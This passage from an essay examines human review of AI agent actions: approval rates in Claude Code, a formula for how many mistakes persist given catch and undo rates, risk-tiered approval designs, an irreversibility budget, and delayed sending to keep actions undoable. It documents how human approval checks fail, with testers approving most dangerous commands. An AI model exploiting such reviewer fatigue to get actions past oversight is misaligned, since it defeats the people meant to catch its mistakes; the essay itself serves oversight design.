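By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of the individual requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's later figures. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. It is more worrying given that people in the experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

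The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. They make one decision about a whole task when they review a plan, which may give them a better reason to read the plan. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

### Reviewing what nobody can undo

The harder an action is to undo, the more depends on the review before it. Let N be the number of actions, e the share that are mistakes, c the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches beforehand, and u the share of the remaining mistakes that somebody later notices and undoes. The number of mistakes that last is then:

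N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − u)

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 14% of the mistakes beforehand. About 17 get through. If the actions are reversible and a weekly check finds and undoes 80% of those mistakes, three or four remain. If the actions are irreversible, all 17 remain, or 19 if the reviewer gets tired and catches only 5%.

Asking for approval more often may therefore make things worse, as IMDA warned in Singapore's framework for agents. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest blocking the most dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. Shi and DiFranzo similarly want people to focus on steps that are hard to reverse, are very uncertain or affect someone other than the user.

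Asking for approval less often probably helps, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that it isn't enough. Even early in a session, before the requests had piled up, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The later decline could also be due partly to tiredness from a long session. People may need a different kind of request as well as fewer of them. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. For example, a recruiter could read the CV and write down her own view before seeing the score.

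Classifying one action at a time can also miss damage that builds up. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a paper on military AI agents, proposes an irreversibility budget. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent has to stop for a person's approval once the total reaches a set limit. If a rejection email scored 0.1 and the limit were 5, a hiring agent would have to stop after 50 emails. In the earlier example of a fault that rejected 300 people overnight, the agent would have stopped before sending the other 250 emails. The paper illustrates the idea with an invented drone mission but does not test it, and someone would still have to choose the scores and the limit.

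An employer could also keep the emails reversible until noon the next day by having the agent draft them in the evening and send them then. Until they are sent, they would meet all three conditions for exact restoration, because the applications are unchanged, the recruiter can delete the drafts herself, and no applicant has seen one. If she finds the fault at nine, she can delete all 300.
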